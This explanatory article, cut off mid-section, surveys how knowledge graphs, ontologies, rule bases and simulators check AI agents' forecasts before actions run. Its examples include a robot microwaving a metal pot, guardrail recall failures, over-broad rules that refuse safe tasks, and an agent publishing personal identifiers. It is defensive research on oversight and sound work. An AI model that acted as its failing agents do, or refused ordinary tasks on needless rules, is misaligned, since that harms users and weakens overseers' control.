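# Knowledge graphs, rules and simulators as checks on AI agents' predictions of what their actions will do

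## What the agent predicts and what it is checked against

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out, in software or through a robot's body. Most current agents run on neural networks. Some learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In others, a large language model, a network that predicts text, chooses the next action. Both kinds can be wrong about what an action will cause. Before an action takes effect, an external check compares it, or the result the agent expects, with knowledge held outside the network. That knowledge can come from knowledge graphs, written rules, formal models or simulators.

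A household robot that uses a language model to plan its actions might have to heat food in a metal pot. The model plans to put the pot in the microwave, close the door and switch the oven on, and it predicts that the food will be warm. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance page *Microwave Ovens*, metal reflects microwaves, so the food cooks unevenly and the oven may be damaged. The prediction is partly wrong, and the wording of the plan doesn't show this.

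### State, action and forecast

A state is the condition of the world at one moment. For example, the pot is on the counter, the microwave is shut and off, and the food is cold. An action turns one state into the next. The agent's prediction is what it expects the action to cause, whether it states this expectation or only acts as if it were true.

A precondition is what must be true for an action to work, and an effect is what the action changes. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of language models' plans for cooking, defines every action in this form. Grabbing takes an object as its argument. Its preconditions are that the agent's hands are empty and that the object can be grabbed, and its effect is that the agent holds the object. An entry for switching on a microwave might have a closed door as its precondition and hot contents as its effect. The robot's plan meets that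 precondition but is wrong about the effect.

A world model is anything that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state, whether it is neural, symbolic or a mixture. The term is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy, which maps what an agent has observed to its next action, can implicitly contain a world model. The most useful definition for checking forecasts is the narrow one in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), where a world model is an approximation, with bounded error, to the true probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′.

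Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent need not state a forecast to have one. Their procedure offers the agent either-or goals, and each choice shows which of two outcomes the agent treats as easier to bring about. Enough such choices fix an approximate world model. If the agent can handle goals of up to n successive sub-goals, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, then the recovered probability differs from the true P by no more than

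√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This leaves considerable room for error about rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an outcome with a probability of 0.01 can be off by about 0.02, so a competent agent may act as if the outcome never occurred. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage such as a ruined oven. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

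### Four kinds of store

A store is knowledge kept outside the agent's network in a form people can inspect. The four common forms give different results for the pot.

A knowledge graph records facts as links between things, such as a link from this pot to the material metal. It doesn't identify hazards on its own. An ontology adds a formal vocabulary of classes and properties, plus axioms, which are general statements from which a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ontology-based check that handles this case. One axiom defines unsafe microwave usage as a microwave that is on and contains a metal object, and another states that every pot is metal. The reasoner can therefore derive the hazard without a record of what this particular pot is made of. The second axiom is useful but,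 taken literally, false, because some pots are ceramic, which the FDA lists among the usual materials for microwave containers.

A rule base holds if-then statements, such as "if the action switches on a microwave with metal inside, refuse it." Such a rule rejects an action without any description of what happens to the food.

A formal transition model, such as SIMMER's, lists actions with their preconditions and effects and applies them to compute the next state. Its predictions are only as detailed as the effects someone wrote down. If the entry for switching on a microwave lists only "contents become hot", the model repeats the robot's mistake. Adding a condition on the container's material would correct it.

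A simulator also computes the next state, by running a program that imitates the environment, often with physics and images. In the household simulator AI2-THOR, switching on a microwave with a potato inside makes the potato cooked and hot, according to documentation from Ai2, the research institute that develops it. Each object has a list of materials, which can include metal, but the documentation describes no effect of metal on heating. Stanford Vision and Learning Lab's *Extended States and Logic States* describes a similar scheme in another simulator, iGibson 2.0, where an object's temperature can change when it is near or inside an active heat source. If a robot rehearsed its plan in either simulator, the result would probably match its forecast.

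### When a fact is missing

Suppose the store doesn't record the pot's material and no axiom implies it. Classical planning languages and most databases make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the store neither contains nor implies as false. Ontologies make the open-world assumption, which treats it as unknown. What happens to the pot depends on the assumption and the rule's wording.

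| Rule | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the container is metal | "Metal" counts as false, so the action goes ahead | The rule settles nothing |
| Allow only if the container is microwave-safe | "Microwave-safe" counts as false, so the action stops | The rule settles nothing |

Wu and colleagues chose the open-world assumption because a robot's sensors miss things. In their examples, a closed-world check would treat a liquid with no flammability record as non-flammable. It would also reject a plan to cook on a stove only because the store held no record that the stove works.

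The open-world assumption does not by itself make a check cautious. A check that searches for derivable hazards and passes everything else will pass a pot of unknown material, because no hazard can be derived from a missing value. Designers have to handle missing information explicitly. Wu and colleagues add an unsafe class for a running microwave that contains an object of "unknown" material, and a third verdict, besides safe and unsafe, that sends a question to the user. The extra class works only if the perception system has recorded the material as "unknown", since an empty field would not trigger it.

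### The steps of a check

Whatever the store, a check begins with grounding, which means translating the real situation and the proposed action into the store's terms. A camera image becomes statements such as "Pot_1 is on the counter", and a phrase in the plan becomes a specific action on a specific object. The check then derives its own result from the store, which may be a verdict (unsafe usage) or a predicted next state (food unevenly heated), and compares it with the proposed action or the agent's forecast. Based on the comparison, it can allow the action, block it, explain the problem to the agent, or abstain because the store does not settle the matter.

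Deriving the result usually requires considering more than one action. In Wu and colleagues' example, the plan has seven steps, and the hazard appears only at the last, when the robot switches the microwave on. Picking up a pot and closing a door are harmless by themselves. A check of each action alone, without a running record of where the pot had gone, would miss the hazard.

The comparison is simplest when the agent has stated its prediction, such as "food evenly hot", because the check can then compare that prediction with the state it has derived. If the agent hasn't stated one, the check may treat the plan's goal as the prediction, or it may skip the prediction and test the derived state against a list of hazards.

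*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, distinguishes between verifying a whole plan before execution, verifying each action just before it runs, and analysing the record afterwards. Analysing the record may improve the next plan, but it happens too late to change what the agent does with this oven.

The response can be advisory or binding. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. With an advisory response, the agent sees a prediction of the action's consequences but can ignore it. With a binding response, a gate either admits the action or returns it for revision, and the revised action must pass the gate again.

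### How a check fails

A check can miss a bad action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a good one. Papers label these errors differently. Wu and colleagues call a failure to reject an unsafe task a false positive, whereas Zhao and colleagues treat risk as the positive class, so the same failure is a false negative.

A check can be accurate overall and still miss bad actions. If five of a hundred proposed actions are bad, a check that passes everything is 95 per cent accurate and misses all five. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in language models that predicted the risks of an agent's actions. The models had fairly high accuracy but were poor at detecting the risky cases.

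Coverage is the share of the agent's relevant errors about which the store holds correct information, and the check can't catch a larger share than that. For example, a store whose only microwave rule is about metal doesn't cover heating plain water in a clean cup. The FDA warns that this water can heat past its boiling point without appearing to boil, then erupt when someone moves it. Ideally the check would abstain in such cases, but this is hard to arrange because a missing rule can mean either that an action is harmless or that the store doesn't cover it. Abstaining also has a drawback, since a person or another system must then decide.

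A check matters most for silent failures, where an action has the wrong effect but raises no error. When a robot tries to chop vegetables without holding a knife, the attempt fails at once and the robot can make a new plan. Lu and colleagues contrast this with what they call latent failures, which break no precondition and give no feedback at the time. In their example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board and later prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, so bacteria reach the salad even though every step succeeds. Similarly, the microwave may run for its full time, and the robot then records a success and serves food that is cold in the middle.

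### Permission, prediction and acceptability

Three questions about a proposed action are easily confused: whether it is permitted, whether it will do what the agent expects, and whether the result is acceptable. The robot may well have its owner's permission to use the microwave, so its plan would pass a permissions check, but its prediction that the food will be evenly warm is still wrong. A ruined microwave would be unacceptable even if the robot had predicted it.

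An agent's forecast can be right even when the result is bad. For example, an agent with authority to delete files may delete exactly the files it meant to, but destroy something its user needed. A wrong forecast can also be harmless, as when food comes out a little cooler than a robot expected.

Checking a forecast means asking whether the action will do what the agent predicts. Many systems address this only as part of judging whether the action is acceptable. The reasoner in Wu and colleagues' system determines that the microwave is in a hazardous state, but not how warm the food will be. The same system's ontology classes any throwing action as unsafe, which requires no prediction. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the predictor returns a risk label, a list of predicted constraint violations and a written reason, so its output is also about acceptability. But a verdict on a future state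 depends on some prediction of that state, explicit or not, and is unreliable when the prediction is wrong. The main measure in the review by Dantas and colleagues, the safe success rate, covers both questions. It is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while also meeting the safety requirement, so an agent that does nothing scores zero, however safe it is.

### Why the check sits outside the network

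The network could review its own plan. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on reasoning and planning tasks, self-critique often made models' answers worse than their first guesses, while a sound external verifier improved them. The case against self-review is weaker for newer models. In Lu and colleagues' cooking tasks, a second pass with a checklist cut the number of GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures from 56 in 100 to 14. For Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, the same procedure cut the number only from 52 to 46.

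The better argument for an outside store is that its knowledge doesn't come from the network that made the forecast. A second pass uses that same network, and if the network failed to account for the metal the first time, it may well do so again. A store can supply the missing fact, and people can read the entry and correct it.

Checking a prediction against a store helps only if the store holds something relevant to the mistake and its errors differ from the agent's. A second language model may not meet the second condition, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Stores that contain no neural network can also share the agent's errors. For example, a simulator that heats everything in a microwave the same way, whatever the container, would repeat the robot's error about the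 pot and approve the plan.

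## How often agents mispredict the effects of their actions

How often agents mispredict the effects of their actions depends on how much of the outcome a forecast has to get right and how far ahead it looks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) comes closest to measuring the forecasts that agents make while they work. The team took the reasoning a mid-sized Qwen model wrote during tasks in a computer terminal, found the turns where it predicted what would happen next, and compared each prediction with the terminal's real response. The predictions were right 69.9 per cent of the time, and 78.3 per cent after the team trained the model to predict how environments respond. Neither figure includes forecasts that the agent acted on without stating them.

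Most other studies test a language model as a world model by having it predict what an action will lead to. They measure the knowledge a forecast relies on, and their results vary widely.

### One step ahead

The easiest test of prediction is multiple choice. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on recorded sessions with websites and desktop software. Each model was given the current screen and an action, and had to choose the true next screen from two candidates. The false candidate was the most similarly worded screen from the same session. The three models chose correctly 77, 81 and 86 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so if a model guessed whenever it could not identify the next screen, a score of 77 per cent means it could identify the screen in only 54 per cent of cases.

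Writing out an action's result is harder than recognising it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models' predictions in five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. They tested seven general models, giving each at most three worked examples, and two small models that they had trained on many recorded interactions with each environment.

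| Environment | Best general model | Best trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 99% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (calls to many software tools) | 0% | 49% |

The first two environments follow a limited set of fixed rules, which the small models learned almost completely. Search results and the output of arbitrary tools are less regular. Exact matching also lowers some scores, since TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways. But the general models did worse than the small models in every environment, so they lacked knowledge that the recorded interactions contained.

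Models can mispredict the effects of an action even when they have complete information about the environment. In *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the full current state, the call to a software tool and the tool's program code, and must list every resulting change. The benchmark has 400 cases, and the seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the action changed nothing, the models predicted the right state in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. When it changed something, they were right in only 10 to 23 per cent, or 19 to 25 per cent with extended reasoning. The near-perfect scores mean little by themselves, because a program that always answered "no change" would also get 100 per cent on those cases.

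Accuracy generally fell as the number of changes grew. On a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53 to 81 per cent of cases right with one change, 22 to 39 per cent with two and 1 to 6 per cent with five. Some bigger updates were easier because they repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

This scoring is strict because one wrong field makes the whole prediction wrong. Some fields also hold a time that the tool reads from a clock, which no one could predict from the code. But such fields occur in only 23 to 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures have another cause.

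The Qwen Team used a more forgiving measure. A language model compared 2,170 predicted responses with the real ones and graded the predictions from 0 to 100 for qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 4.8 56.6 and the team's own specialised model 58.7. No model scored above 38 on web search, where the content keeps changing. These grades don't measure how often the predictions were correct. The results of these one-step tests may not hold for the stronger models released since.

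### Many steps ahead

Mei and colleagues also asked their three models to write procedures for tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, itself one of the three, then judged whether each procedure fitted the software, including whether the buttons existed and the steps worked in that order. Without help, 50, 55 and 65 per cent of the models' procedures fitted. Giving the models relevant tutorials raised every score to at least 85 per cent. The unaided scores are lower than those for choosing the next screen, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, because writing a procedure also requires choosing actions and guessing wouldn't produce a score of 50 per cent.

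Long forecasts would be fragile even if single steps were fairly reliable. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a forecast of n steps is wholly right with probability pⁿ. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, this gives

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every step of a 10-step forecast right about 60 per cent of the time, and every step of a 20-step forecast right about 36 per cent of the time. To get all 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, it would need about 99.74 per cent accuracy per step, or one error in roughly 390 steps.

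Real errors are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands one program will make many mistakes there and few elsewhere. Suppose its accuracy per step is 100 per cent in the familiar half of its tasks and 90 per cent in the unfamiliar half. The average is still 95 per cent, but now 56 per cent of its 20-step forecasts are entirely right across all tasks, and only 12 per cent are in the unfamiliar half.

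Errors can also cause further errors. If a robot wrongly predicts that a door will be shut after step 3, it will plan step 4 around a shut door, and the predicted state can drift further and further from the real one. This doesn't necessarily change the 36 per cent, since a forecast with one mistake already can't be wholly right.

A forecast can contain mistakes and still be good enough for the task. Li and colleagues let agents act inside one of their trained models, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In TextWorld, the model predicted the next response exactly 71 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, about 18 per cent of five-step forecasts would be exactly right. Yet the replayed actions succeeded 92 per cent as often as the agents did when they worked in the real environment from the start. In WebShop, the replayed actions succeeded only 67 per cent as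 often, mainly because the model simulated the varied search results poorly.

Real observations can stop this drift. When the WebShop simulation began with real search results, the figure for agents using GPT-4o rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100. An agent that checks the result of every action therefore doesn't face the full 20-step calculation, but checking afterwards doesn't help if the action has already done permanent damage.

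### Forecasts of risk

Zhao and colleagues found that models are poor at detecting risky actions. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on recorded runs of agents doing digital office work and household tasks. Each model saw the history and a proposed action, then had to say whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The questions reached up to six actions ahead in the office tests, counting the proposed action as the first, and up to three in the household tests.

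In one example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing personal identifiers and then acknowledges that the operation is finished. Only the third action is risky, and a model that sees only the proposal to read the report should predict this.

Recall is the share of risky actions that a model flags. For several models it dropped markedly beyond the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen because harmless actions usually dominate the accuracy figure. If a fraction r of actions is risky, then

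accuracy = r × recall + (1 − r) × share of harmless actions passed.

Suppose one action in ten is risky, and a model flags 80 per cent of the risky actions and passes 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 93.5 per cent. If it instead flags only 30 per cent of the risky actions, its accuracy drops only to 88.5 per cent. If it also stops raising false alarms, its accuracy is 93 per cent, even though it misses 70 per cent of the risky actions.

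The decline wasn't uniform. Some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tests, and the Qwen Team's specialised model kept fairly steady recall in the office tests when it judged the later action directly. Predicting each intermediate step first didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B looked six actions ahead with the full safety rules, this approach gave higher accuracy but lower recall than direct judgement.

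Some of these misses may not be errors about what an action does. Access to a task's full safety rules could improve recall, which suggests that models sometimes didn't know what counted as a violation. To predict further ahead, a model must also guess what the agent will do next, so a model that misses the leak in the example may not have expected the agent to publish the report.

### Wrong forecasts and bad actions

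An agent's rate of forecasting errors can differ from its rate of bad actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. Its prediction accuracy rose from 46 to 57 per cent, and its single-attempt success rate on tasks rose from 11 to 37 per cent. When they repeated the training with observations taken from the wrong moments, prediction accuracy fell to 27 per cent, but the success rate still reached 35 per cent. Most of the improvement in success rate therefore didn't depend on better forecasts.

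An agent may also have the right information and fail to use it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs from the models' reports and internal activity, and found that these beliefs were often more reliable than the models' behaviour. Correcting the agent's forecast wouldn't fix this kind of failure, but checking the action itself might stop it.

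### Four kinds of forecast error

Different errors require different knowledge to catch. A missed precondition is a requirement the agent overlooks or doesn't know about. In an example from the Qwen Team, an agent was connecting a mailing list to the mail server Postfix. It predicted that a new routing rule would be enough because it assumed Postfix chose a route before checking the recipient. Postfix checks the recipient first, so it rejected the mail, and the agent kept trying similar settings until it ran out of time.

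Models also predict failures based on preconditions that don't exist. When a tool was about to add three wildlife sightings to a database, four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted that it would reject them. Three of the four wrongly treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. A definition that lists exactly what the action requires would expose both kinds of mistake.

An agent may predict an action's main result correctly but miss a side effect. One tool in the same benchmark records the return of borrowed equipment by updating four fields and creating a log entry. Five models left the log entry out of their predictions, and GPT-5.4 included it under the wrong identifier. To catch these errors, a store needs a full list of the action's effects, including those unrelated to the agent's goal.

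An agent that compares only the tool's reply with its expectation can miss its own mistake. For four of the seven models, 50 to 64 per cent of the wrong predictions in cases with three or more changes came with a correctly predicted reply.

An agent can also understand an action perfectly but mispredict its effect because it is wrong about the current state. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that marking a task complete would fail because the task was already complete, although the record it was given listed the task as "in progress". General rules can't correct this kind of error without an up-to-date record of the current state.

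Agents can often find the missing facts themselves. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026), an agent predicts the effect of each action that would change something, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests them using earlier observations or actions that change nothing. It acts only if the tests confirm none of these problems. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, this method's success rate was higher than the strongest alternative's by 14.9 percentage points with the model's thinking mode on and 25.2 points with it off.

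Some consequences of an action appear only after a later event, as when bacteria from an unwashed chopping board reach a salad. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, asked models to predict changes in small simulated worlds where other characters and processes also act. They scored predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented changes. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 0.41 to 0.52 when predicting changes up to their next decision, but only 0.14 to 0.16 when predicting the results of a proposed plan. The test used only six worlds, so the exact scores are uncertain. To catch delayed consequences, a store has to carry the effects of each action forward and include changes that the agent doesn't cause.

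## Checking plans against ontologies and written rules

To follow delayed consequences, a check can update a description of the world after each action and apply general rules to every new state. Such rules, and the programs that reason with them, are much older than language models. Expert systems applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s, was an attempt to write down general common sense, and it came to include more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc be used to reject false statements from language models, though they acknowledged that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described combining Cyc with language models as "purely an idea for the future" in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing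 its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, and recommended a simpler, open-source reasoner. Wu and colleagues also considered Cyc for their household robot, but chose a small general vocabulary that they could fill with their own axioms.

### How VIRF checks a plan

VIRF, a system by Wu and colleagues, keeps general knowledge separate from facts about the current kitchen. The general knowledge consists of axioms, such as "every pot is metal". The facts are in a scene description that lists the kitchen's objects with their states, materials and positions. A model that reads both images and text produces this description in three passes. It finds the objects, examines a cropped image of each, and then works out where they are relative to each other.

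A language model reads the user's request and the scene description and writes a plan. The verifier copies the description and tries out the plan on the copy. For each action in turn, it does the following:

1. It checks that the action's preconditions hold.
2. It adds the action's effects to the copy.
3. It runs the reasoner on the axioms and the new state.
4. It looks for any object that the reasoner has placed in a class of hazards.

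A plan can receive one of three verdicts. If the plan is "safe", the robot can carry it out. If it is "unsafe", the planner receives an explanation and either writes a new plan or gives up. If the verdict is "unknown", VIRF asks the user for the missing information, adds the answer to its knowledge and starts again. The paper's detailed pseudocode for the verifier returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so it is less clear how VIRF reaches an "unknown" verdict than an "unsafe" one.

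Wu and colleagues point out that even putting a cat in a microwave would count as "safe" if no axiom covered it. General axioms reduce this risk, since one axiom about living things in microwaves would cover cats.

The reasoner takes one to two seconds per step, which is too slow for a robot's reflexes but acceptable for planning. To save time, VIRF first simulates the whole plan, which is quick, and then runs the reasoner on all the resulting states in parallel.

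### Proving that the microwave plan is hazardous

In the microwave example, the initial scene description contains a closed microwave, m, and a pot, p. It doesn't record what p is made of. Two axioms from the earlier example matter here: the definition of unsafe microwave usage and the claim that every pot is metal. In the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind most ontologies, they are roughly:

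UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(PhysicalObject ⊓ ∃hasMaterial.Metal)

Pot ⊑ ∃hasMaterial.Metal

The symbol ≡ means that both sides describe the same things, ⊓ means "and", ∃contains means "contains at least one", and ⊑ means "every … is".

The robot finds the microwave, picks up the pot, returns to the microwave, opens it, puts the pot in, closes the door and switches it on. After the fifth action, the description includes the fact that m contains p. The reasoner can already derive that m contains metal, but m is off, so it doesn't meet the definition. The seventh action changes its state to "on", and the proof goes through:

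1. p is a pot, and every pot is metal, so p is metal.
2. m contains p, so m contains a metal object.
3. m is a microwave, it is on, and it contains a metal object, so m is a case of UnsafeMicrowaveUsage.

The definition covers pots in microwaves without a rule written for that case. It would also catch a metal fork or a steel bowl, provided that the knowledge store recorded or implied what they were made of.

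The planner receives a report that lists the seventh step, the axiom and the facts that led to the conclusion. In a similar example in the paper, the robot has to heat soup in a metal pot. After the report, the planner changes the plan so that the robot pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats it there. If the pot is actually ceramic, people can see from the first line of the proof which axiom to correct.

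### Axioms from safety documents

VIRF's kitchen ontology has 114 axioms. Nine concern basic actions, 13 are hand-written common-sense rules, and 92 come from safety documents. But another appendix lists 23 hand-written rules under a heading that gives the number as 30.

Wu and colleagues drew the 92 axioms from about 40 documents, including guidance from food-safety agencies and fire departments. For each topic, a search system found relevant passages, and Gemini 2.5 turned them into draft axioms, citing the sentences it used. Software matched the terms in each draft to the existing vocabulary and tested whether the draft contradicted other axioms. An expert then compared each draft with its source and accepted, edited or rejected it. When sources disagreed, official standards took priority over manufacturers' warnings, and both took priority over general advice.

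The model drafted 124 axioms. The experts accepted 63 unchanged, made minor edits to 21 and major edits to 8, and rejected the other 32. Three experts finished the work in two days, at about three and a half minutes per axiom. Some drafts were too broad, such as a rule about all liquids that should have covered only flammable ones. Others described hazards that the source didn't mention. A consistency test wouldn't necessarily catch either kind of mistake, since an axiom can be false without contradicting any other.

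Even the approved axioms can be too cautious. One classes a knife as dangerous if it has touched both raw meat and vegetables, which covers the kind of delayed contamination that agents often fail to predict. But the simplified version in the paper doesn't mention washing, so it would also flag a knife washed in between.

### Results in simulated kitchens

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and hazardous household tasks in the simulator AI2-THOR. They first revised the benchmark by correcting or removing impossible tasks, adding hints about hidden objects, and relabelling some tasks as unsafe, such as microwaving a whole potato, which can burst. Gemini 2.5 wrote the plans in every version of the system.

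The table relabels the paper's "false positives" as misses (unsafe tasks not refused) and its "false negatives" as false alarms (safe tasks refused).

| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
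| VIRF, rejecting without explanation | 0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| VIRF, document axioms only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| VIRF, hand-written axioms only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Full VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Full VIRF failed to refuse 12.1 per cent of the unsafe tasks, yet none of its final plans contained a hazardous action. In those cases, the planner must have produced a plan that left out the dangerous part of the request.

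Most of the improvement in safety came from giving the planner the rules. When Wu and colleagues translated the ontology into ordinary sentences and put them in the prompt, the share of hazardous plans fell from 11.9 to 0.9 per cent, or about two plans in 210. The full system produced no hazardous plans, but this is not clearly better, because a system with a true rate of 1.4 per cent would also produce none in about one in twenty tests of that size.

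The explanations had a clearer benefit. When the planner received only VIRF's verdict that its plan was invalid, it completed 63.4 per cent of tasks and wrongly refused a third of the safe ones. With full explanations, it completed 77.3 per cent and wrongly refused a fifth of the safe ones. One explanation was usually enough, as the safe tasks VIRF completed took an average of 1.1 rounds of revision.

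In another comparison, a planner without the full loop received a single VIRF report on each task it had failed. It then completed 76.8 per cent of tasks and produced no hazardous plans. But it received help only on the failed tasks, including safe ones it had refused, and a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't know which tasks those were.

All these results depend on scene descriptions that a person had verified. Wu and colleagues photographed each scene from several angles, merged the automatic descriptions and had an expert correct the remaining errors. In a separate test on 30 scenes, the automatic system scored 76.3 per cent for identifying objects. The reasoner therefore achieved its 0 per cent result with accurate facts, and a robot that relied on its own cameras would probably do worse.

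VIRF received the verified description, but the planner that had the rules in its prompt didn't. Some of VIRF's advantage over that planner, including completing 77.3 per cent of tasks rather than 70.5 per cent, may therefore come from better information about the kitchen and not from the reasoner.

VIRF also worked less well with weaker planners. With Qwen-72B, it reduced hazardous plans from 11.0 to 1.3 per cent and raised task completion from 36.0 to 47.6 per cent, but false alarms rose from zero to 30.1 per cent. The remaining hazardous plans presumably passed the verifier, so a formal proof system doesn't guarantee safety when its axioms are incomplete. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF completed no tasks and refused almost every safe one.

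### Which axioms made the difference

Adding only the document axioms barely reduced the share of hazardous plans, from 11.9 per cent for the planner alone to 11.0 per cent. The hand-written axioms reduced it to 1.0 per cent.

The benchmark partly explains this difference. About 45 per cent of its hazards involve throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping something, and four of the hand-written rules ban those actions outright. AI2-THOR has no raw meat or children, so the benchmark can't test many of the hazards that the documents describe.

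Wu and colleagues therefore tried VIRF on three extra scenes with generated images: ammonia next to bleach, a child holding a knife, and a pan of hot oil that the user wanted to pour water into. They report that VIRF refused all three requests, while a model without the ontology planned to go ahead. But they label the plans for the second and third scenes as "expected", so these examples are weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

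Broad hand-written rules also cause false alarms. One rule flags any mug or cup in a microwave as dangerous because it might have metal parts, so the rule would stop a robot from reheating coffee. Another flags a kettle on a stove burner. With only the hand-written rules, the system refused 23.7 per cent of safe tasks, compared with 16.5 per cent for the planner alone.

Adding the document axioms to the hand-written ones reduced false alarms to 20.2 per cent and raised task completion by about seven percentage points. The improvement is surprising because new axioms in this kind of logic can only add conclusions, so they can only make the verifier stricter. It must therefore come from the planner, which may have received more useful explanations, or from random variation between runs.

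### Requests that mix safe and unsafe tasks

Judging a request as a whole doesn't work well when only part of it is dangerous. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven running with its door open. A good check would let the robot move the mitt but not leave the open oven running.

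The RuleGraph system splits the request into smaller tasks and removes the harmful ones. It turns six general principles, such as never creating a hazardous condition, into specific rules about the objects in the room. For each relevant rule, a language model then writes a separate plan for the remaining tasks. A simulator rejects plans that break a precondition, such as picking something up with full hands, and a language model judges whether each plan follows its rule. RuleGraph combines the plans in pairs and checks each new plan against all the rules it has to satisfy. Starting from eight rules, it reaches a single plan in at most three rounds.

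Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 requests, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one, and used GPT-4o throughout. RuleGraph handled 83.5 per cent correctly, meaning it completed every legitimate task and no harmful ones. The earlier systems RoboGuard and SafePlan, and a simpler method with one plan and one judge, handled 16 to 20 per cent correctly. These three allowed the harmful outcome in 5 to 14 per cent of cases, while RuleGraph never did. RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a separate set with no harmful tasks.

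The test requests favour RuleGraph because its developers designed them to expose the weakness of judging everything at once. The graph also accounts for only part of the result. When a single planner had to satisfy all the rules together, with the other stages unchanged, the system still handled 67.0 per cent of requests correctly, although it allowed two harmful outcomes. Most of the gain over the earlier systems therefore probably came from splitting up the request. Only the precondition check works without a language model, so the planner and the judge could make the same mistake about a hazard.

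RoboGuard uses formal logic for its final check, but a language model writes the formulas. In the oven example, the model wrote a rule that the robot must never switch the oven off, when the rule should have stopped the robot from leaving the oven on. RoboGuard applied this rule correctly and approved the dangerous plan. In another case, a user wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it in a closet. The model banned only switching the detector off, and also required the detector to end up on the closet shelf.

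Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard approved to an incorrect formula. Dantas and colleagues also identify translation from ordinary language into formal rules as a source of errors. VIRF's experts edited or rejected about half of the rules the model drafted, so a system that uses such drafts without review may enforce many faulty rules.

### Requirements for software actions

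Software agents can use similar rules, often with more reliable information about the current state. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ontology that links each type of action to the states of the world it can require, establish, invalidate or observe. Tools that do the same thing share the same links, so developers don't need to write separate rules for every email program or database.

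Before each action, SecureGARD compares the action's requirements with the facts it has verified so far:

missing requirements = required states − verified states

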